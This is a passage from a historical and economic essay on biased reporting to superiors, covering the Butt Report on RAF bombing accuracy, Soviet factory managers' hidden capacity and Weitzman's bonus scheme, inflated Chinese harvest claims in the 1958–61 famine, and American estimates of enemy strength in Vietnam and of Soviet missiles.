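His senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, had better arguments. The weather in June and July had been unusually bad, the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties, and squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least.

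If the sorties were chosen at random, 500 were enough to estimate a figure of one in three to within about four percentage points. Biased selection would matter much more, but Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February 1942, later said that commanders gave the cameras to their best crews. If he was right, Butt's figures overstated the accuracy of the force as a whole.

Bad weather may have made the results worse, but it cannot explain all the failures, because three in five of the crews who claimed an attack under a full moon were more than five miles from the target. Crews kept getting lost after that summer. On 1 October 1941 Bomber Command sent aircraft to Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, and reports placed them over 27 other towns.

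Crews in May 1942 had better navigation equipment than those of 1941, but they were just as certain of their reports. *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of Canada's official history of its air force, quotes Harris on a raid against Mannheim that month. Many crews were "most definite" that they had bombed the town, and some described its river and streets of fires. Night photographs showed that almost the whole force had bombed burning forest and possibly decoys.

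Nobody seems to have repeated Butt's comparison on a random sample, so the exact figure of one in three remains uncertain. But his result for all sorties, about 22%, falls within the range Peirse had given privately ten months earlier. Post-war studies also concluded that 49% of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

### Scientists at headquarters and better instruments

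Churchill called the report "a very serious paper" and asked Portal for proposals. Portal suspected that the figures were off, but agreed that the problem was perhaps the greatest the force faced. Cherwell had likewise told Churchill that even if the figures were wrong, they were striking enough to show that navigation had to improve. Officers had spent months debating whether bombs missed by 300 yards or 1,000, which hardly mattered when an aircraft was over the wrong district.

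In September 1941 Bomber Command set up an operational research section, a group of scientists who studied the force's operations to find out what worked. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) names its head as Basil Dickins and shows that Fighter and Coastal Commands already had such sections, so Butt does not deserve all the credit for the new one. Dickins's staff collected the records of thousands of flights, reconstructed each raid as well as they could and compared it with the plan. They measured success by the number of bombs that hit the target per aircraft lost.

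Wakelam argues that the section was not timid, even though it worked for the commander whose results it measured. Dickins recalled that his commanders welcomed frank criticism even when they had not asked for it. His fond memory of his old headquarters is weak evidence, but Wakelam also quotes the staff's minutes from the time. In July 1942 the scientists reviewed twelve attacks on Essen, and a senior officer replied that they had proved "the inefficacy of our present methods". Harris ordered the bomber groups to study the review and brief crews from it before the next attack. In January 1943 the section reported that even expert crews sometimes failed to find the target. Reports of failure were useful to the commander because the section's job was to improve the next raid.

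New instruments let crews find their position without relying on what they could see. One of these, Gee, was already under development when Butt reported, and it first guided a raid in March 1942. Two ground stations sent radio pulses together, and the difference between their arrival times put the aircraft somewhere on a known line. A second pair of stations gave another line, and the aircraft was where the two crossed. *The Offensive at Risk* reports that operational research found Gee doubled the number of aircraft reaching the target area, but even a good reading placed an aircraft only within a zone three or four miles long. When 69 crews received orders to bomb Cologne by Gee alone, some bombs fell ten miles away.

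More accurate devices followed. Oboe, which let ground stations track an aircraft and signal when to release its bombs, came into use in December 1942. H2S, a radar that showed the crew a rough picture of the ground, was introduced a month later. Webster and Frankland (1961), in *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, credit Oboe, H2S and new marker bombs with the great advance in night bombing of whole towns during 1943.

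### What to do with an accurate figure

The shift to area bombing, the bombing of whole towns, had begun before the Butt Report. In December 1940 crews had orders to attack the centre of Mannheim, and the July 1941 orders named towns as the targets for nights without good moonlight. The report's figures made attacks on railway yards look hopeless, which left towns as the remaining targets.

In September 1941 the Air Staff worked out how many bombers it would take to destroy 43 of them. They took as their measure the German raid on Coventry, which had dropped about a ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants:

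15,000,000 people ÷ 800 = 18,750 tons on target each month

18,750 ÷ 0.25 = 75,000 tons to send, if a quarter of the aircraft attack the target

75,000 ÷ 3 tons per aircraft = 25,000 sorties a month

25,000 ÷ 6.25 sorties per aircraft = 4,000 bombers

Portal told Churchill that with 4,000 bombers he could break Germany in six months. His planners had accepted the force's poor accuracy and argued for a force four times as large as perfect accuracy would have required. Churchill replied that if only a quarter of the bombs hit their targets, better accuracy could quadruple the force's effect without any new aircraft. He also doubted that bombing alone would decide the war. Portal answered that Britain had already committed itself to that strategy and would need a new one if Churchill no longer believed in it. Churchill kept the building programme but warned against expressing such confidence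 "in terms of arithmetic". In November, after 37 of 400 aircraft failed to return from one night's operations, the government told Bomber Command to save its strength for the spring.

In February 1942 a new directive made the morale of the enemy's population, particularly industrial workers, the command's focus. Others who accepted that night bombing was inaccurate preferred different targets. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, the scientists Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett wanted more of the effort directed against U-boats, while some senior air officers wanted to attack the German aircraft industry. Cherwell supported area bombing and argued that destroying workers' homes was worthwhile in itself. Yet closer study of the British cities he cited found no panic, and air raids had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5%.

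Cherwell had used photographs to test the claim that crews reached their targets, but he had no comparable evidence of how bombing would affect German morale. Webster and Frankland conclude that heavy bombing failed to make Germans stop resisting. German arms production rose steeply in 1943, even though the bombers were doing far more damage than in 1941.

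## Production reports in planned economies: hidden capacity and invented harvests

In a planned economy, the pay and sometimes the freedom of an official who reports production depend on the figures he submits, because the state uses them to decide what to demand of him next. By contrast, the bomber crews of 1941 gained little by misreporting where their bombs fell.

A planner has to set production targets for factories and farms, whose managers know their capacity far better than the planner does. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce, while Chinese officials in 1958 reported a harvest almost twice the real one. Both groups worked under communist parties that set targets centrally, so central planning alone can't explain whether a report will be too high or too low.

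### The manager's hidden reserve

*Factory and Manager in the USSR* (Berliner, 1957) draws on seven months spent among former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons. They said that managers in the 1930s and 1940s hoarded plant capacity, workers and materials. Planners set tight output targets and supplies often failed to arrive, so a manager who admitted everything his factory could do had no reserve.

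Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year, but its manager reports only 100 to give himself a safety margin, and his plan is set at 100. If a late delivery of steel cuts his output by a tenth, he still makes 108 and meets the plan. If he had reported 120 and the plan had matched, the same delay would have left him 12 units short.

Managers had the same reason to pad their requests for inputs. If planners cut every request by a fifth, a manager who needs 100 tonnes of steel has to ask for 125, and one who asks for 100 gets 80. When planners see factories manage on less than they requested, they will conclude that the cuts were right. Managers also relied on agents called tolkachi, who used personal connections to get supplies that had not arrived through the plan.

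Officials inside the Soviet Union made complaints similar to those of people who had left, who may exaggerate the country's faults. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, quotes a Moscow party secretary who said that many managers were "clinging firmly to obsolete equipment". If a factory proposed a technical improvement, planners added the expected saving to its target, and the manager faced a penalty if the saving did not appear.

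Managers in planned economies had reason to hide capacity because good performance now brought a harder target later, a problem known as the ratchet effect. Planners based each year's plan on the previous year's results, so a manager who could make 120 units against a target of 100 had reason to stop at 102 or 103. Holding back output is harder to detect than a false statement about capacity, because an auditor could count every unit that left the factory and confirm the output figures without learning that the factory could have made more.

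A manager who missed his target had the opposite motive, to make his output look larger. One way was to raise prices, which increased the total value of the same goods. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison, 2006) includes this hidden inflation in a model of Soviet firms from 1930 to 1990. The same factory could therefore understate its capacity and overstate its output.

### Paying a plant to name its own target

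In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a bonus scheme meant to reveal hidden capacity. Under the scheme, which Weitzman (1976) analysed in *The new Soviet incentive model*, planners first set a tentative target and a basic bonus for meeting it. The plant could then name a higher or lower target, which raised or lowered the bonus at a fixed rate per unit. After production, the bonus rose for every unit above the named target or fell for every unit short of it.

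Suppose the tentative target is 100 and the plant can make exactly 120. The plant earns 0.3 for each unit it adds to the target and 0.2 for each unit it produces above the target it named, and it loses 0.5 for each unit it falls short. The table shows what it earns on top of the basic bonus.

| Target named | For raising the target | For output above it | For shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
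| 100 | 0 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 120 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 130 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 0 | −0.5 × 10 = −5 | 4 |

The plant does best by telling the truth. If it names 119 instead of 120, it gives up 0.3 for promising the last unit and gets only 0.2 for delivering it as a surprise. If it names 121, it gains 0.3 for the promise and loses 0.5 for failing to keep it. The scheme works whenever

0 < rate for output above target < rate for raising the target < rate for shortfall

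Planners can set these rates without knowing the plant's capacity. The tentative target affects the size of the bonus but not the best number for the plant to name, which would still be 120 if the tentative target were 80 or 110. Soviet rules required the shortfall rate to be at least 30% above the rate for raising the target, and the rate for extra output to be at least 30% below it.

Under the older scheme, a manager's statement about his capacity was close to cheap talk, and he wanted planners to believe it was low. The new scheme made a false statement costly to him. Planners could have avoided the problem by dropping targets and paying a flat rate per unit, but then they would not have known in advance who would produce what. Weitzman points out that a shortage of a part other factories need can be a disaster, while an unexpected surplus is practically worthless.

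A real manager doesn't know exactly what he will produce. Suppose his output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 105 and 135. Adding one unit to the named target gains him 0.1 if he goes on to meet it (0.3 − 0.2) and loses him 0.2 if he doesn't (0.5 − 0.3). He should therefore raise the target until he is exactly twice as likely to meet it as to miss it:

chance of meeting the target = (shortfall rate − raising rate) / (shortfall rate − above-target rate) = 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3

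That gives a target of 115, although his output will average 120. A planner who knows the rates can correctly read the answer as a figure the plant expects to reach two times in three. Formulas for scoring forecasts use the same principle.

Planners can also choose how cautious the manager's figure should be. If they raise the shortfall rate to 1.2, he will name 108, which he will meet nine times in ten. A cautious figure might suit steel, because a missing tonne stops work in other factories. Weitzman recommended setting the three rates in proportion to the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected extra unit and the loss caused by a missing one. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously worked out what the rates should be. A manager who dislikes risk will name a lower figure than the formula gives, so planners who don't know his attitude to risk can't work out exactly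 what he expects to produce.

### The second year

This assumes the manager thinks only about the current year. Suppose instead that the target he names this year becomes the tentative target for next year, while the basic bonus stays the same. If he names 120, he earns 6 extra in the first year and nothing extra after that. If he names 100 every year and makes 120, he earns 4 extra each year. After two years, he has earned 8 extra by understating his capacity, compared with 6 by reporting it honestly.

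Planners might notice the extra output and raise next year's target to match. The manager can prevent this by making only 100. He gives up a single payment of 6 but avoids making another 20 units every year from then on. If the extra work costs an honest manager the equivalent of 2 a year, he has used up his 6 after three years and is worse off from the fourth.

Under the Soviet scheme, planners were supposed to prevent this by fixing the numbers for each year at the start of a five-year plan and not changing them. A plant that named 120 would then earn 6 a year, or 30 over the whole plan, compared with 20 for a plant that named 100 and made 120. Weitzman thought the delay made the ratchet effect considerably less acute, although managers would still suspect that a conspicuously good performance would bring a heavier burden in the next plan. He left this problem out of his formal model. *The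 New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) began to address it with a two-period version.

The delay helps only if managers believe planners will keep their promise. The instructions let planners reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and Soviet authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. Once a plant has revealed that it can make 120, a planner who needs more output has a reason to ask for it. The minister who promised to fund only radars she was 90% sure of had the same difficulty.

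Grigoriadis concludes in a lecture on the scheme that it failed in practice because planners raised the target in the next period. Weitzman wrote while enterprises were still adopting the scheme, and had only scattered reports that some found it hard to understand or apply. He called it a clever innovation and waited to see how it would work. He also suggested using it in American government contracts, for example to learn the likely cost of a pilot nuclear reactor from the firm that would build it. The scheme seems better suited to a single project like that, because the firm has no target for the next year to worry about.

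### The harvest of 1958

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output rapidly. He bypassed the central planners and pressed local officials directly to grow more grain. They competed to report record yields, which people called "satellites" because the figures were astronomical. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) describes how Mao praised these claims, which he could use against colleagues who opposed his plan, and how the party's newspaper, People's Daily, celebrated them in hundreds of articles.

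Officials at every level of government inflated their statistics. The reported national grain total, added up from local figures, was 88% too high for 1958 and 59% too high for 1959. Actual output was falling by then, partly because of farming methods the officials had promoted.

The claims affected how much food farmers could keep. After each autumn harvest the state collected grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. According to He and Wu, the central government told local officials to collect 80 to 90% of the surplus, or what a farming community produced beyond its own needs.

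Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes, needs 70 for food and seed, and must give the state 85% of its reported surplus. If its officials report truthfully, the county gives up 25.5 tonnes and keeps 74.5. If they report 120 tonnes, the apparent surplus is 50, so the state takes 42.5 and the county keeps 57.5, well below what it needs. If they report 188, in line with the national exaggeration for 1958, the state's share is slightly more than the entire harvest.

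The state's actual grain collections peaked at almost 30% of national output, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Between 1957 and 1959, the amount it collected rose by 40% while output fell by 13%, so its share of the crop grew by about 60%.

Officials who had announced record harvests could not easily admit that the grain didn't exist, so they accused farmers of hiding it. They searched farmers' homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations. Famine became widespread early in 1960, when villages ran out of the grain they had kept from the 1959 harvest. The government did not begin a systematic response until that summer, after many of the deaths had occurred. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

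Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned the other leaders of a possible famine at a meeting in July 1959, but they did not act. Many did not believe that harvests had fallen, or blamed any fall on poor enforcement of collective farming.

Their disbelief had some basis in experience. Village leaders had often under-reported their harvests to keep grain for themselves, win support from the peasants or hold down the government's expectations. In the late 1950s, newspapers published a list of "ten evils" that included under-reporting by local officials. A leader learns almost nothing from reports of a poor harvest if villages make them in good years as well as bad, and in 1959 truthful reports looked just like the earlier false ones.

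### Ambition, fear and fixed quotas

Researchers disagree about why the state took so much. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, pointed to the ambitions of provincial leaders. The party's Central Committee had full members and lower-ranking alternate members. The Politburo, a group of about 20, ranked above both. Most of its members had been revolutionaries since long before 1949, and it was very hard for anyone without that background to join (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). Full members therefore had little hope of promotion, while an alternate could become a full member and gain much greater privileges and power.

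Kung and Chen reported that provinces run by alternates had about 3% higher excess grain collection and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They wrote that political rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate.

These figures are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review, which published the article, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it may contain errors that "make the core findings unreliable". The possible errors include wrongly compiled indicators and inaccurate descriptions of the statistical models, and the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) had tested the idea again by comparing officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. He found a gap in grain collection three times as large as the average gap between full and alternate members. This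 supports the argument about careers, but Kung also co-wrote the original article, and neither study directly measures false harvest reports.

He and Wu examine the reports and stress officials' fear more than their ambition. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people "rightists", many of them after Mao had invited criticism, and sent victims to labour camps and collective farms. In 83 counties with suitable records, an average of 60% of the victims were government officials. An official who had seen this happen to his colleagues could show his loyalty by claiming a huge harvest.

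He and Wu use data from about 1,400 counties and find that officials in counties with more purge victims were more likely to exaggerate output, and exaggerated it by more. Those counties also lost more grain to the state and had more deaths. Counties with harsher purges may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also compared counties that had come under communist control at slightly different times during the civil war. Those that came under control slightly later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality. The study is still a working paper, but it gives the most direct evidence of why officials invented harvests.

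Meng and colleagues calculate that in 1959, after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that preventing deaths required about 800, and that even heavy labour and healthy child development required less than 1,900. So the countryside as a whole had enough food, and the famine must have come from the way it was distributed. Death rates were also higher in provinces that produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect.

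They attribute this to regional quotas that the state fixed in advance from old harvest figures and could not adjust when the harvest failed. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. The harvest is normal four years in five and 20% lower in the fifth. The government sets quotas that would give all three places the same amount on average, and collects them whatever the size of the harvest.

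| Tonnes, rounded | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Average expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat after a poor harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The most productive region goes hungry, although the poor harvest of 336 tonnes is more than the 300 needed to feed everyone. Dividing it equally would have given each place 112 tonnes. Nobody in this example lies, and the planners know how often harvests fail, but they can't act on the actual harvest in time.

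To test the idea, Meng and colleagues compared estimates of what the government would have expected each province to produce and what the province actually produced. They based the second estimate on weather, land and population because officials had inflated the harvest reports. Deaths rose where production fell short of expectations, and the researchers attribute 32 to 43% of famine deaths to the inflexible quotas, although they describe the calculation as crude. They also used the 1990 census to see how many people born in each famine year had survived, county by county. The census, like the cameras in Butt's bombers, gave them evidence that did not depend on the original reports. It showed the same pattern, with fewer survivors where natural conditions favoured grain.

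The two accounts disagree about how quotas were set. According to He and Wu, quotas rose with the harvests that counties claimed, while Meng and colleagues say officials usually based them on harvests at least two years old. Old harvest figures alone seem unlikely to explain a 40% rise in collections within two years, so exaggeration or greater demands from the centre probably contributed. Meng and colleagues accept that inflated reports could have made the problem worse. But in their data the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous in pursuing the Great Leap, so political zeal can't explain why they suffered more. Fear helps explain why some counties claimed and gave up more grain than others, and fixed quotas help explain why the best farmland had the most deaths.

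The central government blamed local leaders for misleading it. Their reports were false, but blaming them also suited the government, which had rewarded the claims and ignored a warning from its own defence minister.

### Why managers hid strength and officials invented it

Soviet managers and Chinese officials both knew that a high claim would lead the state to demand more. A Soviet manager had to meet that demand from his own factory, and he lost his bonus if he failed. He risked little by claiming less, because planners could not see his spare capacity and expected managers to plead difficulty anyway. A Chinese official won praise as soon as he announced a record harvest, while a low figure might get him labeled a rightist. When the higher quota arrived, he could meet it for a time by taking food that the farmers needed.

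Weitzman's formula rewards exaggeration if the penalty for shortfall is too small. In the earlier example, the plant can make 120 units and the manager earns 0.3 for each unit added to the target. If the penalty for each unit of shortfall is cut from 0.5 to 0.1, a manager who names 200 gains 30 for the higher target and loses 8 for missing it by 80 units. He ends up with 22, compared with 6 for telling the truth, and each further unit he promises earns him another 0.2. To discourage exaggeration, the penalty has to exceed the reward for promising more, and it has to fall on the person who makes the promise.

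A change in incentives can also reverse a reporter's bias, as it did for the American commanders who rated partner forces. Chinese village leaders who had hidden grain from the state came under pressure in 1958 to report more grain than they had.

After the famine, the Chinese government kept its method of collecting grain largely unchanged but took much less, reducing its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. When output per person later fell by 5 to 10%, there was no famine. Meng and colleagues suggest that officials may have accepted that some miscalculation was inevitable. A smaller quota left villages with enough food to survive when the planners' figures were wrong.

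## American estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam and the Soviet Union

The American command's estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam were also, unusually, a measure of its commander's success. The United States fought there mainly by attrition, trying to kill or capture communist troops faster than the other side could replace them. In mid-1967 its command in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), predicted that the war would soon reach a "crossover" point, when enemy losses would exceed replacements. A fall in the MACV staff's count of enemy forces was therefore evidence that their own commander, General William Westmoreland, was winning.

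The initial estimate of enemy strength mattered as much as the losses. If, to use invented numbers, the enemy lost 5,000 more people a month than it recruited, a force of 300,000 would last five years and a force of 600,000 would last ten. A president might persuade voters to accept five more years of war but not ten.

### The rival counts

The enemy's regular units were fairly easy to count. It was harder to count the irregulars of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, who ranged from armed guerrillas to part-time militia defending their own hamlets. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history Harold Ford wrote for the agency he had served as a senior analyst, describes how little work lay behind the estimate of irregulars by MACV, the American military command in Vietnam. MACV kept the figure at 112,760 for more than a year and a half. A count that precise should have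 changed during heavy fighting if MACV was still updating it.

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, compared the official figures with documents captured from the Viet Cong. In one province the two differed by a factor of ten, according to the economist Oliver Latham in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*. Adams went to Vietnam, read stacks of raw reports at headquarters, and by December 1966 estimated the enemy's total strength at 600,000.

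| Estimate | Irregulars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, December 1966 | – | 600,000 |
| CIA's Office of National Estimates, January 1967 | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| MACV, May 1967 | 112,760 | 292,000 |
| CIA, May 1967 | – | about 500,000, perhaps more |
| Saigon agreement, September 1967 | no figure | 249,000 |
| National estimate, November 1967 | guerrillas only, 70,000–90,000 | 188,000–208,000 |

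Adams's superiors put one of his early memos in a folder marked "indefinite hold", but he was still able to argue his case. An internal CIA paper lists the occasions when he did so, including a conference in Honolulu in February 1967 and the drafting of that year's national estimate. George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, advised in January 1967 that MACV's total should perhaps be doubled.

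The captured documents were imperfect evidence, because a Viet Cong roster is also a report from a subordinate, and a local official could have padded it to please his superiors. The CIA's analysts had leanings too. Ford writes in *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam* that they were well known to have been fairly pessimistic about the war for decades. The admissions of MACV's own officers are stronger evidence. In July 1967 Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the section that counted the enemy, privately told George Allen, Carver's deputy at the CIA, that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. Allen was on Adams's side of the dispute, but Hawkins later testified to much the same in court.

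### Whether militia belong in the count

MACV had a reasonable argument for leaving the militia out of the count. Militia members were part-timers, hard to define and thinly documented, and MACV's officers thought they mattered little to the enemy's war effort. A total that combined hamlet guards with regular soldiers would not have measured the force the enemy could send into battle. The militia had also existed all along, so adding them would have made the enemy appear to be growing. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the higher figures.

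Carver replied that the Viet Cong made considerable use of irregulars and often gave them combat tasks. The CIA's station in Saigon pointed out that the irregulars did work that uniformed, full-time troops did on the American side. A comparison of the two armies that left out the irregulars would therefore count those jobs only on the American side.

Leaving out the militia also distorts calculations of attrition. Suppose that 10,000 enemy fighters die in a month and 3,000 of them are militia. If the command subtracts all 10,000 from a total that never included militia, its estimate of the remaining force will be 3,000 too low. After a year at this rate, it would be 36,000 too low.

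In private, MACV's side relied less on these arguments than on how a higher figure would look. Robert Komer, who ran the programme to win over the countryside, told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point", because somebody would leak a larger one to the press. Ambassador Ellsworth Bunker warned the White House that such a leak would be "devastating". The two sides could have settled a dispute about definitions by listing troops and militia in separate columns, but MACV would not accept any number for the militia.

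### The bargain in Saigon

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had come to doubt MACV's claims of progress. In April 1967 he asked the CIA for regular assessments of enemy strength, although counting troops was normally the military's job. This gave him a second source with no battlefield record to defend. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, then removed much of that advantage by telling the agencies to agree on one figure in a national estimate, a joint judgment of all the American intelligence services.

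MACV and the CIA tried to agree on enemy strength at three conferences in 1967, in Honolulu, at CIA headquarters and in Saigon. According to Jake Blood, they seemed to reach an understanding at first, but it broke down after MACV's intelligence staff got new leaders. In September, Carver cabled Helms from Saigon that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders" and that Westmoreland had in effect capped the estimate at 300,000. Westmoreland's intelligence chief called MACV's figures his "final offer", and Adams complained of "rug bazaar bargaining".

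A few days later Carver gave way and accepted a total of 249,000, with a separate figure of 85,000 for political organisers. He also agreed to give no number for the self-defence militia and similar groups. Adams and Komer later said that Helms had ordered him to settle, which Carver denied. Helms didn't remember a cable giving that order, but said Carver already knew Helms's view that the particular figures didn't matter. Ford notes that Helms was also arguing with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam was working, and may not have wanted a second dispute.

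The national estimate of 13 November 1967 put enemy strength at 118,000 regular troops and at most 90,000 guerrillas, or at most 208,000 in all. The estimate of July 1966 had been 285,000 to 305,000. The new estimate gave its totals at the front and explained only deep in the text that its categories had changed and that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater. MACV meanwhile announced that enemy strength had fallen by 43,000. A CIA officer who saw MACV's draft statement called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village".

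Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, had warned him that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate, so Johnson was not simply misled by these figures. Officials used the low total mainly to persuade the public, but they also used it among themselves, and many seem to have believed it.

### Tet and the courtroom

On 30 January 1968, at the start of the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. Within two days they had struck 39 of the country's 44 provincial capitals and entered the grounds of the American embassy. A review by the intelligence agencies found that estimates of enemy losses and recruitment, among other things, "had degraded our image of the enemy".

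CIA headquarters had not expected the attack either. The agency's Saigon station had sent three warnings of a nationwide offensive, and in the second it said the outcome would probably decide the future of the war. Carver forwarded that one to the White House with a note that it was not the agency's considered view. Analysts who had argued for months that the enemy was far stronger than MACV admitted still expected it to keep fighting a slow war. Their count was better than MACV's, but they could infer little from it about the enemy's plans.

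The Tet offensive did not resolve the dispute over enemy numbers. Forces of many different sizes could have attacked widely and then run out of strength, so both sides could reconcile the offensive with their estimates. Carver, for example, argued afterwards that the enemy's failure to follow up the attack showed that the Saigon figures had been about right.

In 1982 the broadcaster CBS accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to understate enemy strength, and he sued for libel. Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, MACV's intelligence chief until 1967, testified that they had known at the time that the 300,000 ceiling was political and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Allen told the court that the CIA had sacrificed its integrity for public relations. Westmoreland withdrew the suit in February 1985, before the jury could rule on whether he had deceived anyone.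 The testimony is strong evidence that MACV chose its ceiling for political reasons, but weaker evidence for any particular higher number, because the witnesses had their own estimates and not a complete count.

### The missile gap and after

Estimates of the Soviet nuclear arsenal are easier to check, because researchers have since worked out roughly how many weapons the Soviet Union had. The best-known error followed the Soviet launch of the first satellite in 1957, when American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to build intercontinental missiles quickly. In his 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy claimed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, made some of the highest forecasts. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. In September 1961, after searching satellite photographs for the missiles,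 analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The errors changed direction under Johnson, when the agencies reported far fewer launchers than the Soviet Union had. Their estimates caught up with the actual number early in Richard Nixon's presidency, but the agencies then overestimated by a wide margin and mostly continued to do so until the Cold War ended.

Latham asks whether these errors followed the beliefs of the president who received the reports. In his model, an intelligence director wants to keep his job, and the president judges him without knowing whether his reports are true. The director ends up resembling Prendergast's yes-men, although he is trying to look able rather than hard-working.

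Suppose a president is 80% sure that Soviet forces are large. He thinks his director is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 70% of the time). He would expect an excellent director to report "large" with 80% probability, and an ordinary one who reported honestly to do so with 62% probability (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A report of "large" raises his belief that the director is excellent from 50% to 56%, while a report of "small" lowers it to 34%, so an ordinary director whose evidence points to small forces has a reason to hide it.

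The director also runs a risk, because if the truth comes out, a wrong report will expose him as ordinary. Latham assumes that the director starts with no view about the size of the forces, so evidence of small forces leaves him 70% sure that they are small. If his chance of keeping the job rises in step with the president's opinion of him, he does best in this example by reporting honestly when the truth has at least a 48% chance of emerging. Below that, he gains by shading some of his reports. The model predicts that errors will rise with a president's hawkishness, or how large a threat he believes the Soviet Union to be. If, as Latham expects, a president's beliefs matter more when reports are harder to check, hawkishness should have a stronger effect on errors in long-range forecasts.

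Latham uses Vietnam as an illustration, but he misdates a briefing and misdescribes Carver. He writes that by 1969 two newly appointed analysts, one of them Carver, risked their careers to brief Johnson on the higher figures, and that four days later Johnson halted air raids on the North and announced that he would not run again. Johnson made that announcement on 31 March 1968 and left office in January 1969, so the briefing must have taken place in March 1968. Carver was hardly new either, since Ford shows that he had briefed McNamara every week since 1966, and he had conceded the lower figures in Saigon.

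Latham also finds no evidence that the administration demanded convenient reports to win over its opponents. Yet in September 1967 Rostow asked the CIA for a list of only the good news from Vietnam. According to Allen, Rostow then removed the covering note in which Helms said the list was not a true picture. The dispute over enemy numbers seems to have come more from an effort to control publicity than from analysts guessing what the president believed.

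### Did the errors follow the president?

The Soviet reports are a better test of pandering because they went only to the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, and were not written for the newspapers. Latham took 317 figures for Soviet bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles, some for the current year and some forecasts. He calculated the error in each by subtracting the numbers that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compiled in 2003 with an environmental group.

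Latham measured hawkishness in two ways. The first is a standard left–right score based on the positions presidents took on votes in Congress. Alarming intelligence could itself have influenced those positions, so he built a second score from speeches on defence that each man made before receiving security clearance. A word raised this score if the most conservative tenth of the House of Representatives used it more often in defence debates than the most liberal tenth did, and lowered it if the reverse was true. Johnson came out as the most dovish of the seven presidents and Ronald Reagan as the most hawkish.

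The table shows how many extra weapons of each type the reports contained, on average, for each additional point on the score.

| Comparison | Left–right score | Speech score |
|---|---|---|
| All figures | 123 | 128 |
| Current-year estimates | 42 | 68 |
| Forecasts | 164 | 165 |
| All figures, allowing for superpower tension | 83 | 89 |
| One average error per president | 61 | 71 |

One point is a large difference on these scales. A more typical difference between presidents, one standard deviation, is associated with about 60 extra weapons of each type. Both coefficients in the first row are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference between forecasts and current estimates fits the model, but it is significant only at the 10% level.

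The 317 figures come from only seven presidencies, and a president's score doesn't change while he is in office. Latham allows for this in his calculations, but statistical tests are unreliable with so few independent cases. When he reduces the data to one average error per president, the effect shrinks by about half and he can no longer distinguish it from zero. The study circulated as a job-market paper, a draft that new economists show to potential employers and that need not have passed peer review.

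Tension between the superpowers could also explain part of the pattern. When tension is high, voters may prefer a hawk and analysts may fear the worst, without anyone pandering. Latham controls for tension using the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin's judgment of how close the world is to nuclear war. The effect falls by about a third but remains significant. The clock is a rough measure of tension, so controlling for it may not remove the whole problem.

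The speech score may also be affected by secret intelligence, since at least Nixon and Eisenhower had access to it before they gave the speeches that Latham uses. Nixon's score rests on his campaign speeches of 1960, when he had been vice-president for more than seven years and sat on the National Security Council. Eisenhower commanded NATO's forces in Europe for part of the period from which his speeches come.

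Eisenhower's presidency is another problem for the pandering theory. The average error was larger under him than under any other president, yet his speeches score as the third most dovish. When Latham measures errors as a percentage of the true number, which gives more weight to the early years when the arsenal was small, the speech score has no reliable effect, and its sign turns negative once he allows for tension. The effect returns when he drops the Eisenhower years, which he argues were unusual for their fear of the Soviet Union and their poor intelligence. But those years also included the missile gap, the most famous exaggeration of the Cold War, and a theory that works best when they are left out can't explain it.

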